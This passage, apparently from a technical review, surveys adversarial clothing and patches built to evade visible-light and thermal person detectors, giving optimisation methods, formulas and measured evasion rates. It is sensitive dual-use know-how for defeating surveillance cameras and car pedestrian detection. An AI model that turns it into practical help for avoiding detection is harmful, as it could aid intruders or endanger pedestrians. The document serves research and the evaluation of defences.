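3. Move it there with a thin plate spline, the smooth warp used for the 2019 T-shirt.
4. See which triangle it lands in, and find that triangle on the sewing-pattern map.
5. Use the colour at that point.

A colour that moves across a side seam in step 3 now lands on the adjoining piece of cloth. A separate warp changes the 3D shape of the body and clothes. The program also varies the lighting, background and camera angle, and it more often picks angles from which the detector still finds the person.

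### Tests on a 3D model and on real clothes

Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector gave no "person" box with both a confidence of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.1 with the wearer. These digital results are averaged over 37 viewing angles around the model. Bold marks the detector used to compute each pattern.

| Pattern | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Deformable DETR |
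|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 0.85% | 3.31% | 5.76% |
| AdvCaT from Faster R-CNN | **99.36%** | 28.21% | 65.11% |
| AdvCaT from YOLOv3 | 23.74% | **94.59%** | 27.28% |
| AdvCaT from Deformable DETR | 71.73% | 23.26% | **88.77%** |

Each pattern worked very well against the detector it was designed to fool, but the patterns designed for the other two detectors had little effect on YOLOv3. Misplaced boxes explained AdvTexture's high success rate against Faster R-CNN, but not AdvCaT's, which was 95.18% even when any box with an IoU above 0.01 counted as a detection.

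The group tested real clothes only against Faster R-CNN. Three actors turned slowly 3 metres from a camera mounted 1.55 metres above the ground, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per outfit. The detector found the wearer of random camouflage in every frame. An AdvCaT outfit whose pattern was computed without simulating the cloth's movement had a success rate of 19.27%, and one computed with the simulation reached 85.94%.

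Hu and colleagues show the results by viewing angle only as a curve, but the average limits how large any blind spot can be. The detector found the wearer in about one frame in seven. If all those frames came from one side, they would cover about 50 degrees of the full turn. The outfit worked almost equally well indoors and outdoors, at 86.46% and 85.42%. Its success rate stayed above 61.5% within 4 metres of the camera, but that is a short range for a security camera. The test also covered a narrow range of wearers, since all three actors were aged 25 to 27 and 175 to 178 cm tall.

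*PBCAT* (2025), a study of defences, tested detectors on four videos from the designers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. An ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed the wearers, while a version trained to resist such patterns found them in most frames.

### How natural the shirts looked to people

AdvTexture's very low naturalness ratings come from a test that Hu and colleagues ran for AdvCaT. The 93 raters, aged 18 to 57, saw computer-made pictures of the same T-shirt in eight designs, in random order. These are the full results, with 7 as the most natural:

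| Design | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pattern | 6.08 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 5.05 | 1.39 |
| AdvCaT | 4.89 | 1.39 |
| GAN patch (Hu and Kung) | 2.54 | 1.23 |
| KU Leuven patch | 2.05 | 1.06 |
| Xu and colleagues' T-shirt | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| AdvTexture from YOLOv2 | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| AdvTexture from Faster R-CNN | 1.69 | 0.95 |

AdvCaT scored more than two points higher than any other adversarial design. Its score differed from ordinary camouflage's by only 0.16 points, which could easily be chance with 93 raters who disagreed so much. The GAN patch scored surprisingly low for an image chosen to look natural.

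The ratings don't show whether people would notice the outfit. The raters judged pictures of a T-shirt, but the filmed outfit also had matching trousers. Someone in camouflage from neck to ankle may attract attention in an office even if the pattern looks genuine. Even ordinary camouflage scored a full point lower than the other ordinary shirt. An imitation of a plainer fabric might therefore score higher, but the optimisation would probably have less freedom to vary the pattern.

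*CapGen* (2024), which adapts patches to their surroundings, used the same scale and got similar results. Its patch averaged 4.64, compared with 1.73 for the KU Leuven patch and 5.86 for an ordinary texture. It also reports that its patch worked nearly as well as the KU Leuven patch in digital tests, so a patch can sometimes look more natural without becoming much less effective at evading detection.

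### AdvTiles: camouflage built from small squares

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published AdvTiles, designed to give finer control than AdvCaT. In AdvCaT's Voronoi patterns, a few control points determine all the shapes, so moving one to improve a small detail also changes the area around it. AdvTiles instead builds the camouflage from 76 kinds of square tile, each 64 pixels wide.

Every tile has a label on each of its four edges. Edges with matching labels fit together, so blotches can continue from one tile to the next. The optimisation adjusts the position of the coloured areas within each tile, the sharpness of their boundaries, the waviness of their outlines and the space each colour takes up. It also chooses which tile goes in each cell of a grid covering the clothes.

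Choosing a tile raises the same problem as choosing a colour in AdvCaT. Wang and colleagues used a variant called the straight-through Gumbel-softmax:

$$\hat{H} = \mathrm{sg}(H - P) + P$$

$P$ contains the shares of all the tiles for one cell, and $H$ contains 1 for the winning tile and 0 for the others. The operation $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the computer treat the bracketed terms as constants when it calculates how to improve the pattern. The two $P$ terms cancel in the picture, so the detector receives only the winning tile, but the computer still uses the smooth shares in $P$ to calculate improvements.

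If the three options in the earlier example were tiles, the cell would show only the second, but the calculation would use shares of 4.7%, 94.3% and 1.0%. AdvCaT's optimisation, by contrast, feeds the detector slightly mixed colours that the finished cloth won't have.

The AdvTiles loss also rewards the use of many different tiles and penalises mismatched edges and sudden colour changes at the joins.

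Wang and colleagues rendered the clothes on a person with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a body as many soft, partly transparent ellipsoids instead of a mesh. The renderer projects these onto the image and blends them, and every step is smooth enough for the computer to trace a change in the detector's score back to the tiles. The group fixed the ellipsoids' shapes and positions and changed only the colours of the clothes. They varied the viewpoint, distance, light and background during optimisation but didn't simulate wrinkles or body movement, even though simulated cloth had made a large difference to AdvCaT.

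### What the AdvTiles tests measured

Wang and colleagues report an average ASR of 86.2% across several detectors but don't explain which results the average includes. Their detailed comparison uses YOLOv5. Its ASR is the share of people the detector fails to find, and the main text gives no confidence or IoU threshold. All these results are digital:

| Condition | Random camouflage | AdvCaT | AdvTiles |
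|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 12.8% | 73.6% | 97.5% |
| 3 metres away | 16.8% | 65.2% | 95.9% |
| 9 metres away | 32.2% | 29.1% | 60.8% |
| From the front | 24.0% | 49.0% | 98.3% |
| From the side (90 degrees) | 49.3% | 77.0% | 96.1% |
| Vertical angle of 30 degrees | 16.4% | 15.1% | 88.9% |

AdvTiles did best in every row, but the control column shows that some of these scenes were difficult for the detector anyway. It missed nearly half the people in random camouflage when they were seen from the side. At 9 metres, the share of people it missed was only about 29 percentage points higher with AdvTiles than with random camouflage.

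AdvTexture hid people almost as well as AdvTiles when it covered the whole outfit, so the main advantage of AdvTiles should be its appearance. But Wang and colleagues report no human ratings in their main text, so there is much less evidence that AdvTiles looks natural than that AdvCaT does.

When the group computed the pattern on YOLOv8 and tested it on other detectors, its success rate was 97.2% against FCOS, 75.8% against YOLOv5 and 63.2% against YOLO26.

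For the physical test, Wang and colleagues made AdvTiles clothes and compared them with AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage through 360 degrees. AdvTiles had a success rate above 90% at most angles, while AdvCaT's varied widely with the angle. The AdvTiles result is encouraging for a pattern designed without simulated wrinkles, but the main text doesn't give the number of people or frames tested. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This suggests that the filmed scenes were easier for the detector than the digital ones, which included rain, dusk and night.

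### Why the reported results for AdvCaT differ so much

AdvCaT's designers report a success rate of more than 85% on real clothes, but it often looks weak in other groups' papers. UV-Attack, for example, lists it under the name "AdvCamou". All the retests in this table are digital:

| Test | Detector | AdvCaT's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 3D model | Faster R-CNN | 99.36% |
| Hu and colleagues, real clothes | Faster R-CNN | 85.94% |
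| Li and colleagues, fixed pose | Fast R-CNN | 97.20% |
| Li and colleagues, varied poses | Fast R-CNN | 25.50% |
| Zhou and colleagues, camera at 40 degrees | YOLOv3 | 21.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, camera at 70 degrees | YOLOv3 | 58.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, main comparison | YOLOv5 | 73.6% |

Li and colleagues' results suggest that body pose is one cause. They used the same detector and thresholds in both tests, and AdvCaT's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points when the poses varied. Against YOLOv3, the rate also fell, from 93.18% to 23.40%. Hu and colleagues had optimised AdvCaT on a person in a fixed pose, and their actors only turned on the spot. However, Li and colleagues recreated the pattern on their own body model, which may have weakened it. They also report a 25% success rate for AdvCaT on real clothes with free movement.

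Camera height also matters. Hu and colleagues' camera was roughly level with the actors' upper bodies, whereas Zhou and colleagues' simulated cameras looked down at 40 to 70 degrees. Wang and colleagues found that AdvCaT did no better than random camouflage at vertical angles of 15 degrees or more, which supports this explanation. Zhou and colleagues also used a confidence threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5, which lowers the success rate.

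Wang and colleagues' results for AdvCaT are hard to reconcile even with each other. Its success rate was 73.6% in the main comparison but averaged only 49% over the six horizontal angles they tested. Random camouflage, however, had a higher success rate at every horizontal angle than its 12.8% in the main comparison. The two tests must have used different conditions, but Wang and colleagues don't explain the differences in the main text or identify the detector the AdvCaT pattern was computed on. If it was Faster R-CNN, poor transfer could account for much of the weakness, since Hu and colleagues' own Faster R-CNN pattern had a success rate of only 28.21% against YOLOv3.

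All three later groups were presenting rival designs, so they had little reason to tune AdvCaT as carefully as their own. Still, their results on pose and camera height agree with how its designers built and tested it. The success rate of about 86% applies to someone standing upright, 3 metres from a camera that is at chest or head height and runs Faster R-CNN.

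## Clothing optimised for whole walking videos

The people who tested AdvCaT only turned on the spot. Someone walking across a camera's view appears in dozens or hundreds of frames, with their arms, legs and clothes in a different position in each. An intruder alarm needs to detect them in only one, so a success rate counted over separate frames is a poor measure of whether a person can cross undetected.

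Suppose the frames were independent, so that the result in one had no bearing on the next. A garment that evades detection in a share $p$ of frames would then do so in $n$ frames in a row with probability $p^n$. Thirty frames make about one second of ordinary video:

| Share of frames evaded | Chance of evading 30 in a row |
|---|---|
| 57% | about 1 in 21 million |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

The 57% is the filmed result of the 2019 T-shirt against YOLOv2.

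### Why misses come in runs

Consecutive video frames are strongly correlated. A person walking at 1 metre per second moves about 3 cm between frames, so the detector receives nearly the same picture and usually gives it nearly the same score. Misses and detections therefore come in runs, and long disappearances are much more common than they would be if frames were independent.

Two garments with the same attack success rate (ASR) can differ greatly in use if a single detected frame is enough to expose the wearer. For example, two hypothetical garments could each be filmed in ten videos of 100 frames and each have an ASR of 90%. The first fails in every frame of one video and works in all the others, so it gets the wearer past the camera nine times out of ten. The second fails in ten frames of every video, so it never gets the wearer past.

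How often the clothing can fail and still be effective depends on the system it is meant to fool. For cars that track the objects around them, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that an attack on the detector needs a success rate above 98% to affect the tracker. When a car is about to hit someone, how long the detector misses them without a break may matter more. In a test described in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car approached a pedestrian with a patch on A4 paper attached to the chest. From 4 metres away until the collision point, YOLOv4-tiny missed the pedestrian for more than two seconds without a break, though the pedestrian stood still and faced the camera.

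### Simulating a walk

Zhou and colleagues' 2025 design is an outfit of shirt, trousers and hat, which they optimised over entire simulated walks. The method has six steps:

1. Take shop photographs of a patterned shirt, trousers and hat, and transfer each pattern to the garment's UV map.
2. Reduce each pattern to six colours. Convert these to printer inks and back again, which replaces any colour the printer can't produce.
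3. Mark where each colour appears with 600 control points. The program redraws the pattern from these points in the same way as AdvCaT.
4. Animate a body walking at about 1 metre per second, and simulate how the shirt and trousers move with it.
5. Render the walk from a random direction, with the camera 4 metres away and 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal. Vary the lighting and background too.
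6. Run YOLOv3 on the frames and move the control points to lower its scores.

For the cloth in step 4, Zhou and colleagues used HOOD, a neural network already trained to simulate clothing. They randomly varied the fabric from light and soft to heavy and stiff. They also fixed the neckline, shoulder seams and waistband to the body, because simulated clothes otherwise tend to slide off over a long walk. The hat is a rigid dome.

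A plain average over the frames would let the optimisation make up for a few bad frames with many good ones. The group therefore gave more weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident:

$$S = w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_T c_T, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\gamma c_t}}{e^{\gamma c_1} + \dots + e^{\gamma c_T}}$$

Here $S$ is the weighted score for a video of $T$ frames, $c_t$ is the detector's confidence in the box that best fits the wearer in frame $t$, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour bad frames. The program treats the weights as constants when it calculates how to move the control points.

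Zhou and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2. Suppose a video has 90 frames with a confidence of 0.1 and 10 frames with a confidence of 0.9. Each high-confidence frame then gets about five times the weight of a low-confidence one, and the ten high-confidence frames together get 35% of the total weight instead of 10%. This weighting is fairly mild, since even a frame with a confidence of 1 gets only 7.4 times the weight of a frame with a confidence of 0. A much larger $\gamma$ would put almost all the weight on the frame with the highest confidence, which could make the optimisation jump from one frame to another.

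### Results in simulated and real videos

Zhou and colleagues call their main measure the "sequence-level" attack success rate, but it is still based on individual frames. It is the share of frames evaded in each video, averaged over the videos. Two other measures are more informative about a whole walk. These are the detector's average confidence in the worst tenth of each video's frames and the share of videos in which the detector never finds the wearer. The confidence threshold is 0.3 throughout.

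| Design | Frames evaded | Confidence in the worst tenth of frames | Videos with the wearer hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCaT, digital | 40.8% | 86.5% | 4.2% |
| AdvTexture, digital | 80.7% | 48.5% | 36.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, digital | 94.7% | 22.0% | 73.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues, filmed | 86.2% | 51.6% | 39.6% |

Each digital result comes from 432 videos of 218 frames each. An outfit that evaded detection in 94.7% of frames hid its wearer throughout 73.6% of the videos. If the frames were independent, it would have done so in only about seven videos in a million, so the detector's misses are strongly clustered in the same videos.

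For the filmed test, Zhou and colleagues printed the patterns on polyester and a white hat. They recorded 48 videos of about three seconds each from 12 directions, half indoors and half outdoors. YOLOv3 never detected the wearer in 19 of the videos. In the other 29, it detected the wearer in roughly 40 of the 180 frames on average, which is more than enough to trigger an alarm. The results for indoor and outdoor videos are reported only in combination, so the effect of the setting is unknown.

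The test's biggest weakness is its lack of a control garment. The camera was 2.5 to 3 metres high and looked down at about 65 degrees, an angle from which detectors may miss people in any clothes. In the digital tests, even the weakest rival pattern evaded YOLOv3 in 31.8% of frames at 60 degrees. The camera's position therefore probably accounts for some of the 86.2%.

The same caution applies to the transfer results. The group computed the patterns on YOLOv3 alone and tested them on four other detectors, including SSD, an older single-stage design:

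| Detector | Frames evaded, digital | Frames evaded, filmed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% |
| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% |

The patterns worked as well on YOLOv8 as on the detector they were made for, whereas most other studies have found much weaker transfer. Optimising over varied motion and fabric may have produced patterns that exploit weaknesses many detectors share. But transfer would also look better than it is if all five detectors are poor at detecting people seen from above.

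### What the hat adds

Zhou and colleagues also made three reduced versions of the outfit, each without one part of the design, and filmed 48 videos of each:

| Version | Frames evaded, digital | Frames evaded, filmed | Hidden throughout, digital | Hidden throughout, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full outfit | 94.7% | 86.2% | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| No hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| No sequence-level optimisation | 86.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 4.2% |
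| No cloth simulation | 58.3% | 56.6% | 13.9% | 2.1% |

Removing the hat made the outfit about 24 percentage points less effective in both the digital and the filmed tests, a large effect for such a small item. Zhou and colleagues suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to recognise and locate a person. The steep camera angle probably also contributed, because a hat takes up much more of the picture from above than from chest height. The researchers report no test with a plain hat, so it isn't clear how much of the hat's effect comes from its pattern and how much from covering the head.

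The version without sequence-level optimisation evaded detection in more filmed frames than the version without a hat, but it hid its wearer throughout only two videos, while the hatless version did so in six. With such small numbers the difference could be chance, but it still illustrates why an average over frames can't replace a count of whole videos.

Leaving out the cloth simulation did the most damage, and the wearer then stayed hidden throughout only one of the 48 videos.

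In AdvSerial (2026), Huang and colleagues also optimised for long unbroken runs of misses from high cameras. They combined flat patches pasted onto photographs, separate 3D poses and continuous 3D sequences, and used the results from all three to adjust the same pattern. They also tried to hide the joins between repeated tiles. Where two tiles overlap, the program chooses a seam along which their colours match, and it avoids areas where a change of colour would strongly affect the detector. The cost of running the seam through a pixel is

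$$e = (1 + \mu \hat{w})\,\lVert P_1 - P_2 \rVert^2$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the colours of the two tiles at that pixel, $\hat{w}$ is the detector's sensitivity there on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ sets how much sensitivity counts. With $\mu = 2$, for example, the same mismatch costs three times as much at the most sensitive pixel as at the least sensitive one.

In filmed tests, AdvSerial had a success rate of 74.8% against YOLOv5 and lowered the detector's average confidence from 84.30% to 39.38%. The remaining confidence suggests that a system with a low confidence threshold would still detect the wearer in many frames.

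### UV-Attack: averaging over poses

Zhou and colleagues simulated only walking, but Li and colleagues designed UV-Attack, also from 2025, for people who move more freely. UV-Attack replaces the usual hand-built 3D model with one learned from video of a real person.

The model is based on a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that stores a 3D scene as a cloud of coloured points with different densities. To find the colour of a pixel, the program follows the line of sight from the camera and adds up the colours along it:

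$$C = \int T(t)\,\sigma(t)\,c(t)\,dt, \qquad T(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \sigma(s)\,ds\right)$$

Here $c(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the colour and density at distance $t$, and $T(t)$ is the share of light from that distance that reaches the camera. A dense surface such as a shirt therefore blocks whatever is behind it.

An ordinary NeRF is hard to use for designing clothes because the colours are stored in the network's weights. Li and colleagues used a version called UV-Volumes, which outputs a position on the body, instead of a colour, for each pixel. A pixel might belong to the left forearm, 30% of the way across that part's flat image and 70% of the way down. The program then looks up the colour at that point. When the arm moves, the same spot of cloth appears at a different pixel but keeps its colour, and changing the outfit only requires a new flat image. Li and colleagues report that an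 edit takes less than half a second, compared with about two hours for an earlier NeRF of a moving person.

To get a wide range of poses, they combined poses from the person's video with a public collection and fitted a probability distribution to them. They could then draw new poses that appeared in neither source. The goal is a form of expectation over transformation that includes the pose:

$$\min_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\eta,\tau,b}\big[\,s(x(z,\theta,\eta,\tau,b))\,\big]$$

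The picture $x$ depends on the pose $\theta$, the camera $\eta$, the light $\tau$ and the background $b$. The score $s$ is the detector's confidence in the box that best fits the person, and $z$ is the random noise from which Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces the pattern. The program tries many starting noises, then gradually refines the best. It also turns off the generator's usual guidance towards the text prompt, which allows stranger and more effective images.

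In the main digital test, a texture computed on Fast R-CNN had a success rate of 92.75% against that detector, compared with 28.50% for AdvCaT. Li and colleagues rendered five people in 1,000 sampled poses and counted a person as detected only if the confidence and IoU were both at least 0.5. The poses were drawn separately, so the success rate is measured over single images, although the abstract describes a video setting.

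| Design, computed and tested on Fast R-CNN | Success at IoU 0.5 | Success at IoU 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCaT | 28.50% | 25.50% |
| Image generator with one fixed pose | 25.50% | 25.40% |
| UV-Attack with poses from a video | 85.60% | 82.50% |
| UV-Attack with sampled poses | 92.75% | 85.80% |

The texture in the second row was made with the same kind of image generator but a single pose, and it did no better than AdvCaT, so nearly all of the improvement comes from varying the pose. A camouflage pattern like AdvCaT's might also have done much better if it had been optimised over many poses, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

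The researchers filmed real clothes in six settings, at distances of 1 to 5 metres, and took 100 frames from each video. The success rate against the R-CNN detector was between 92% and 98%, and was about the same indoors and outdoors, and at 10 am, 2 pm and 6 pm. No setting reached 100%, so an alarm that needs only one detection would have gone off in all six.

The results also depend on how much of the body the pattern covers:

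| Area covered | R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 23.26% | 41.16% |
| Upper body and arms | 47.38% | 64.67% |
| Upper body and thighs | 56.39% | 66.93% |
| Upper body, arms and thighs | 84.35% | 87.68% |

A wearer who put on a sleeveless top with this pattern but kept their usual trousers would lose most of the benefit.

### Distance

A person crossing a car park may start 40 metres from the camera and end up almost underneath it. Patterns computed by the usual methods mostly fail at long range. In 2024, Cheng, Hu and colleagues traced much of this problem to how designers simulate distance (*Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*). Designers usually just shrink the pattern, but real distance also changes it in other ways.

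Air scatters light, which shifts distant colours towards the colour of the sky:

$$I_d = I\,e^{-\beta d} + I_{sky}\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $I$ is the original colour, $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ is the haziness of the air. If $\beta$ were 0.002 per metre on a hazy day and the sky had a brightness of 200, a black patch (brightness 0) would have a brightness of about 15 at 40 metres.

Blur often matters more. The lens filter and sensor blur the image by a fixed number of pixels, so the blur covers more of the clothing as the person gets farther away. If someone 175 cm tall is 400 pixels tall in the image at 4 metres and 40 pixels tall at 40 metres, a blur 2 pixels wide covers less than 1 cm of cloth at 4 metres and almost 9 cm at 40 metres. Finally, the camera's software adjusts sharpness, contrast and colour.

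Cheng and colleagues built a simulator of these three effects with only 15 adjustable numbers, which they set by photographing printed pictures at seven distances over five days. Adding the simulator exposed a second problem, which is that only large shapes remain visible at long range, and those that fool a detector from far away can fail close up. The group therefore optimised the large shapes first, mainly for distant views, and then added fine detail for close views, with a penalty for changing the large shapes.

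On a patch measuring 72 by 50 cm, the two improvements raised the average success rate against YOLOv5 from 22% to 74%. Increasing the random variation in colour and noise to ten times the usual amount lowered the success rate of an ordinary patch from 22% to 8%.

The averages hide large differences between distances. These are the results for the patch at eight further distances:

| Distance | With the patch | Without a patch |
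|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% |
| 28 m | 97% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 2% |
| 45 m | 65% | 29% |
| 50 m | 100% | 98% |

At 50 metres, the detector missed nearly everyone, with or without the patch. The patch worked extremely well between 15 and 28 metres, but at 9 metres the detector would find an approaching wearer in about six frames out of ten. A system that monitors the whole approach would almost certainly detect them.

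The group also made full outfits and tested them between 3.5 and 41 metres. Against YOLOv5, the average success rate was 76% from the front and back and 61% from the side. A version of AdvTexture reached 37% and 46%, while random-patterned and normal clothes had almost no effect. These controls make the evidence much stronger, but the success rate depends on the IoU limit. When the group counted any overlapping box as a detection, the front and back result fell from 76% to 38%, because the pattern contained small human-like shapes that YOLOv5 recognised as people. Outfits optimised against Deformable DETR and RetinaNet had no such shapes, and their success rates stayed above 65%.

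Later tests confirm that measuring how distance affects a patch requires careful controls. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes tests on life-like cut-outs of people. Patches tended to lose their effect as the camera moved away, but cut-outs without a trained patch also became harder to detect, and the results were erratic.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, propose mapping the range of angles and distances at which a patch works instead of reporting one success rate. They reconstruct a real place in 3D from photographs, add the patch and render it from many positions. The results agreed with real photographs in 99.30% of cases, against 93.54% for the usual method of pasting a warped patch into a picture. For close views from the side, the pasting method predicted high success for patches that almost never worked in reality. They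 studied rigid patches in mostly static scenes, and nobody has yet made such a map for someone walking in adversarial clothes.

### The camera's own processing

Even at the same distance, a patch's success can depend on the camera, because the camera's software removes noise, corrects the colours and adjusts the contrast before the detector receives the picture. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with two ordinary cameras and four phones. The KU Leuven patch had a success rate of 35% with the Canon camera, 20% with the Sony and 0% with the iPhone. A patch of random noise had no effect with any of them.

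To make a patch that works with unfamiliar cameras, the group trained a neural network to imitate camera processing, with six adjustable settings. The optimisation then alternates between changing the patch for 20 steps to hide the person better and changing those settings for 20 steps to make the patch fail. The patch therefore has to work under the processing that weakens it most, much as Xu and colleagues' min-max method concentrates on the harder detector.

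| Patch | Average success over six cameras | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised without simulated camera processing | 70.0% | 55% to 85% |
| With random camera settings | 68.3% | 50% to 80% |
| With the least favourable camera settings | 95.8% | 90% to 100% |

Random settings didn't help, but deliberately unfavourable ones raised the average by about 26 points. Wei and colleagues took only 20 photographs of each patch with each camera, so the differences between individual cameras are uncertain, but the overall gain is too large to be chance. The patch was a flat print carried by one person, and none of the six devices was a security camera. The method hasn't been tested on moving clothes in compressed surveillance video.

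## Clothing that also hides the wearer from thermal cameras

The garments in the earlier cases rely on printed colour, which hardly shows in a thermal image. Thermal cameras work in complete darkness, and some cars and security systems combine them with ordinary cameras. In 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested an outfit of printed cloth and aluminium film on three detectors that combine thermal and ordinary images. The outfit hid its wearer in 74% to 79% of filmed image pairs, while ordinary clothes did so in 15% to 20%.

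### What a thermal camera measures

An ordinary camera records the light that objects reflect. A thermal camera mainly records the infrared radiation that they emit. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of a surface emits:

$$j = \epsilon\,\sigma\,T^4$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $\sigma$ is a constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$. The emissivity $\epsilon$ ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the material. It is high for skin and most fabrics and low for polished metals.

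Ink doesn't change a fabric's temperature or emissivity much. The red and blue areas of a shirt therefore look almost the same to a thermal camera, and the wearer's torso appears as one bright shape. Strong sunlight is a partial exception because it heats dark colours more than pale ones.

A designer can make part of a garment look colder in two ways. Insulation stops body heat from reaching the outer surface, which lowers $T$. Metal film lowers $\epsilon$, even if the film is as warm as the cloth beside it. But metal also reflects radiation from its surroundings, which limits the effect. Take a shirt with a surface temperature of 30 °C in a room at 20 °C. In watts per square metre, the camera's side of the shirt gives off roughly:

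| Surface | Emitted | Reflected from the room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth, emissivity 0.9 | 431 | 42 | 473 |
| Aluminium film, emissivity 0.15 | 72 | 356 | 428 |

A camera that assumes every surface is a perfect emitter would read about 29 °C for the cloth and 22 °C for the film, although both are at 30 °C. If the room were also at 30 °C, the emitted and reflected radiation would total 479 W/m² for both materials, and the film would be indistinguishable from its surroundings in the thermal image.

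The value of 0.15 for aluminium comes from Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*. They argue that patterns based on emissivity are more reliable than heated or cooled ones, because sun and wind change a material's temperature but not its emissivity. They assume that the object is warmer than its surroundings, so their argument doesn't cover the 30 °C room. They tested only simulated patches on vehicles.

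### How detectors combine visible and thermal images

A detector that uses visible (RGB) and thermal (T) images of the same scene is called an RGB-T detector. There are four common designs:

- Early fusion combines the two images before a single network examines them.
- Mid-fusion extracts features from each image separately and then combines the features.
- Late fusion runs a full detector on each image and merges the resulting boxes and scores.
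- Independent detectors examine the two images separately, with no merging.

Researchers expected these systems to resist printed patterns, because a print that ruins the visible image leaves the thermal one intact. Kim, Yu and Ro, in *Multispectral Invisible Coating*, measured this in 2023 at KAIST, a South Korean university. They pasted patches onto people in pairs of images and ran a mid-fusion detector based on Faster R-CNN. These are its AP figures:

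| Patch | Surveillance images | Driving images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 76.3% |
| Visible pattern only | 83.2% | 68.9% |
| Thermal pattern only | 80.9% | 64.7% |
| Both | 12.1% | 19.5% |

A second camera was thus a good defence against a pattern in one band, but a poor one against a pattern in both.

### Insulated clothing from Tsinghua

The first thermal patterns were designed to fool only thermal cameras. In 2021, a Tsinghua group fooled a thermal detector with a board of small light bulbs, but the board worked only from a narrow range of angles, usually the front. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) replaced the board with a shirt covered in blocks of aerogel, a light and highly insulating material.

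Each spot on the shirt either has insulation or doesn't, so the pattern is black and white and resembles a QR code. The group optimised a tile of 20 by 20 squares and repeated it over the cloth, much as in AdvTexture. It chose which squares to insulate using the Gumbel-softmax trick, which AdvCaT uses to choose colours. The loss also penalised insulated squares, to save material and keep the shirt breathable. In the chosen design, 47.3% of the squares were insulated.

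Five people turned in front of a thermal camera at 3, 5 and 7 metres, which gave 900 frames for each garment. The figures show how far YOLOv3's AP fell:

| Garment | Fall in AP |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 4.0% |
| Fully insulated | 22.8% |
| Random insulated squares | 28.3% |
| Computed pattern | 64.6% |

Insulating the whole garment worked no better than insulating random squares. A uniformly cold torso below a warm head probably still has a recognisable outline, whereas the computed pattern breaks up the shape in a way that misleads the detector.

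The shirt's materials cost less than $50, but seven people needed 15 days to make it, and the blocks on the outside looked strange. The group's later coat, described in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, has 36 aerogel squares hidden inside, each 6 cm wide and 6 mm thick. The squares keep parts of the thin outer fabric cooler, so the pattern appears in the thermal image while the coat looks ordinary to people.

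Eight volunteers took part in the coat's physical tests. Against YOLOv9, at a confidence threshold of 0.7, the coat's attack success rate was 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors. A coat with randomly placed squares reached 26.53% and 23.03%, and an ordinary coat 7.12% and 8.38%. The ensemble pattern also worked on real coats, though less well than in digital tests, with a success rate of 57.29% against DINO.

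### InvisDefense: press claims and published measurements

Students at Wuhan University designed InvisDefense, a coat reported in the press in late 2022, to hide the wearer from visible-light and thermal cameras. It has a camouflage print for daytime and four temperature-control modules inside for night. According to the South China Morning Post's *How Chinese students came up with an ‘invisibility cloak’*, a complete set cost less than 500 yuan (about $70), and campus tests showed it could reduce the accuracy of pedestrian detection by 57%. The students used the university's own security cameras for the tests, according to VICE's *Chinese Students Invent Coat That Makes People Invisible to AI Security Cameras*.

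The 57% is hard to interpret because neither article names the detector or its threshold, gives the number of frames, or mentions a control coat. It's also unclear whether the figure applies to the daytime print, the heating modules or both. The team told the South China Morning Post that the coat was the first product to avoid pedestrian detection without looking suspicious to people, but neither article reports a test of how people reacted.

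Wei Hui, who designed the coat's main algorithm, also led *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a study that attached cheap warming and cooling pastes to the body to fool thermal detectors. Each paste has a simple shape drawn on a 3 by 3 grid. A program chooses the shapes and positions by trying many arrangements at once and gradually moving them towards the best ones found so far.

In digital tests on YOLOv5, four pastes succeeded 38.3% of the time, averaged over six sizes, compared with 16.5% for random ones. With six pastes, the rates were 57.7% and 28.2%. The largest pastes were 16% of the person's height across, or 28 cm on someone 175 cm tall, so the best results require covering a lot of the body. For the physical test, the researchers took 112 images from at most 4 metres away, using a small thermal camera attached to a phone.

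The study makes it plausible that a few warm or cold areas can disrupt a thermal detector. It doesn't test the daytime print, so it can't confirm that InvisDefense works against both kinds of camera.

### Transparent film over a printed pattern

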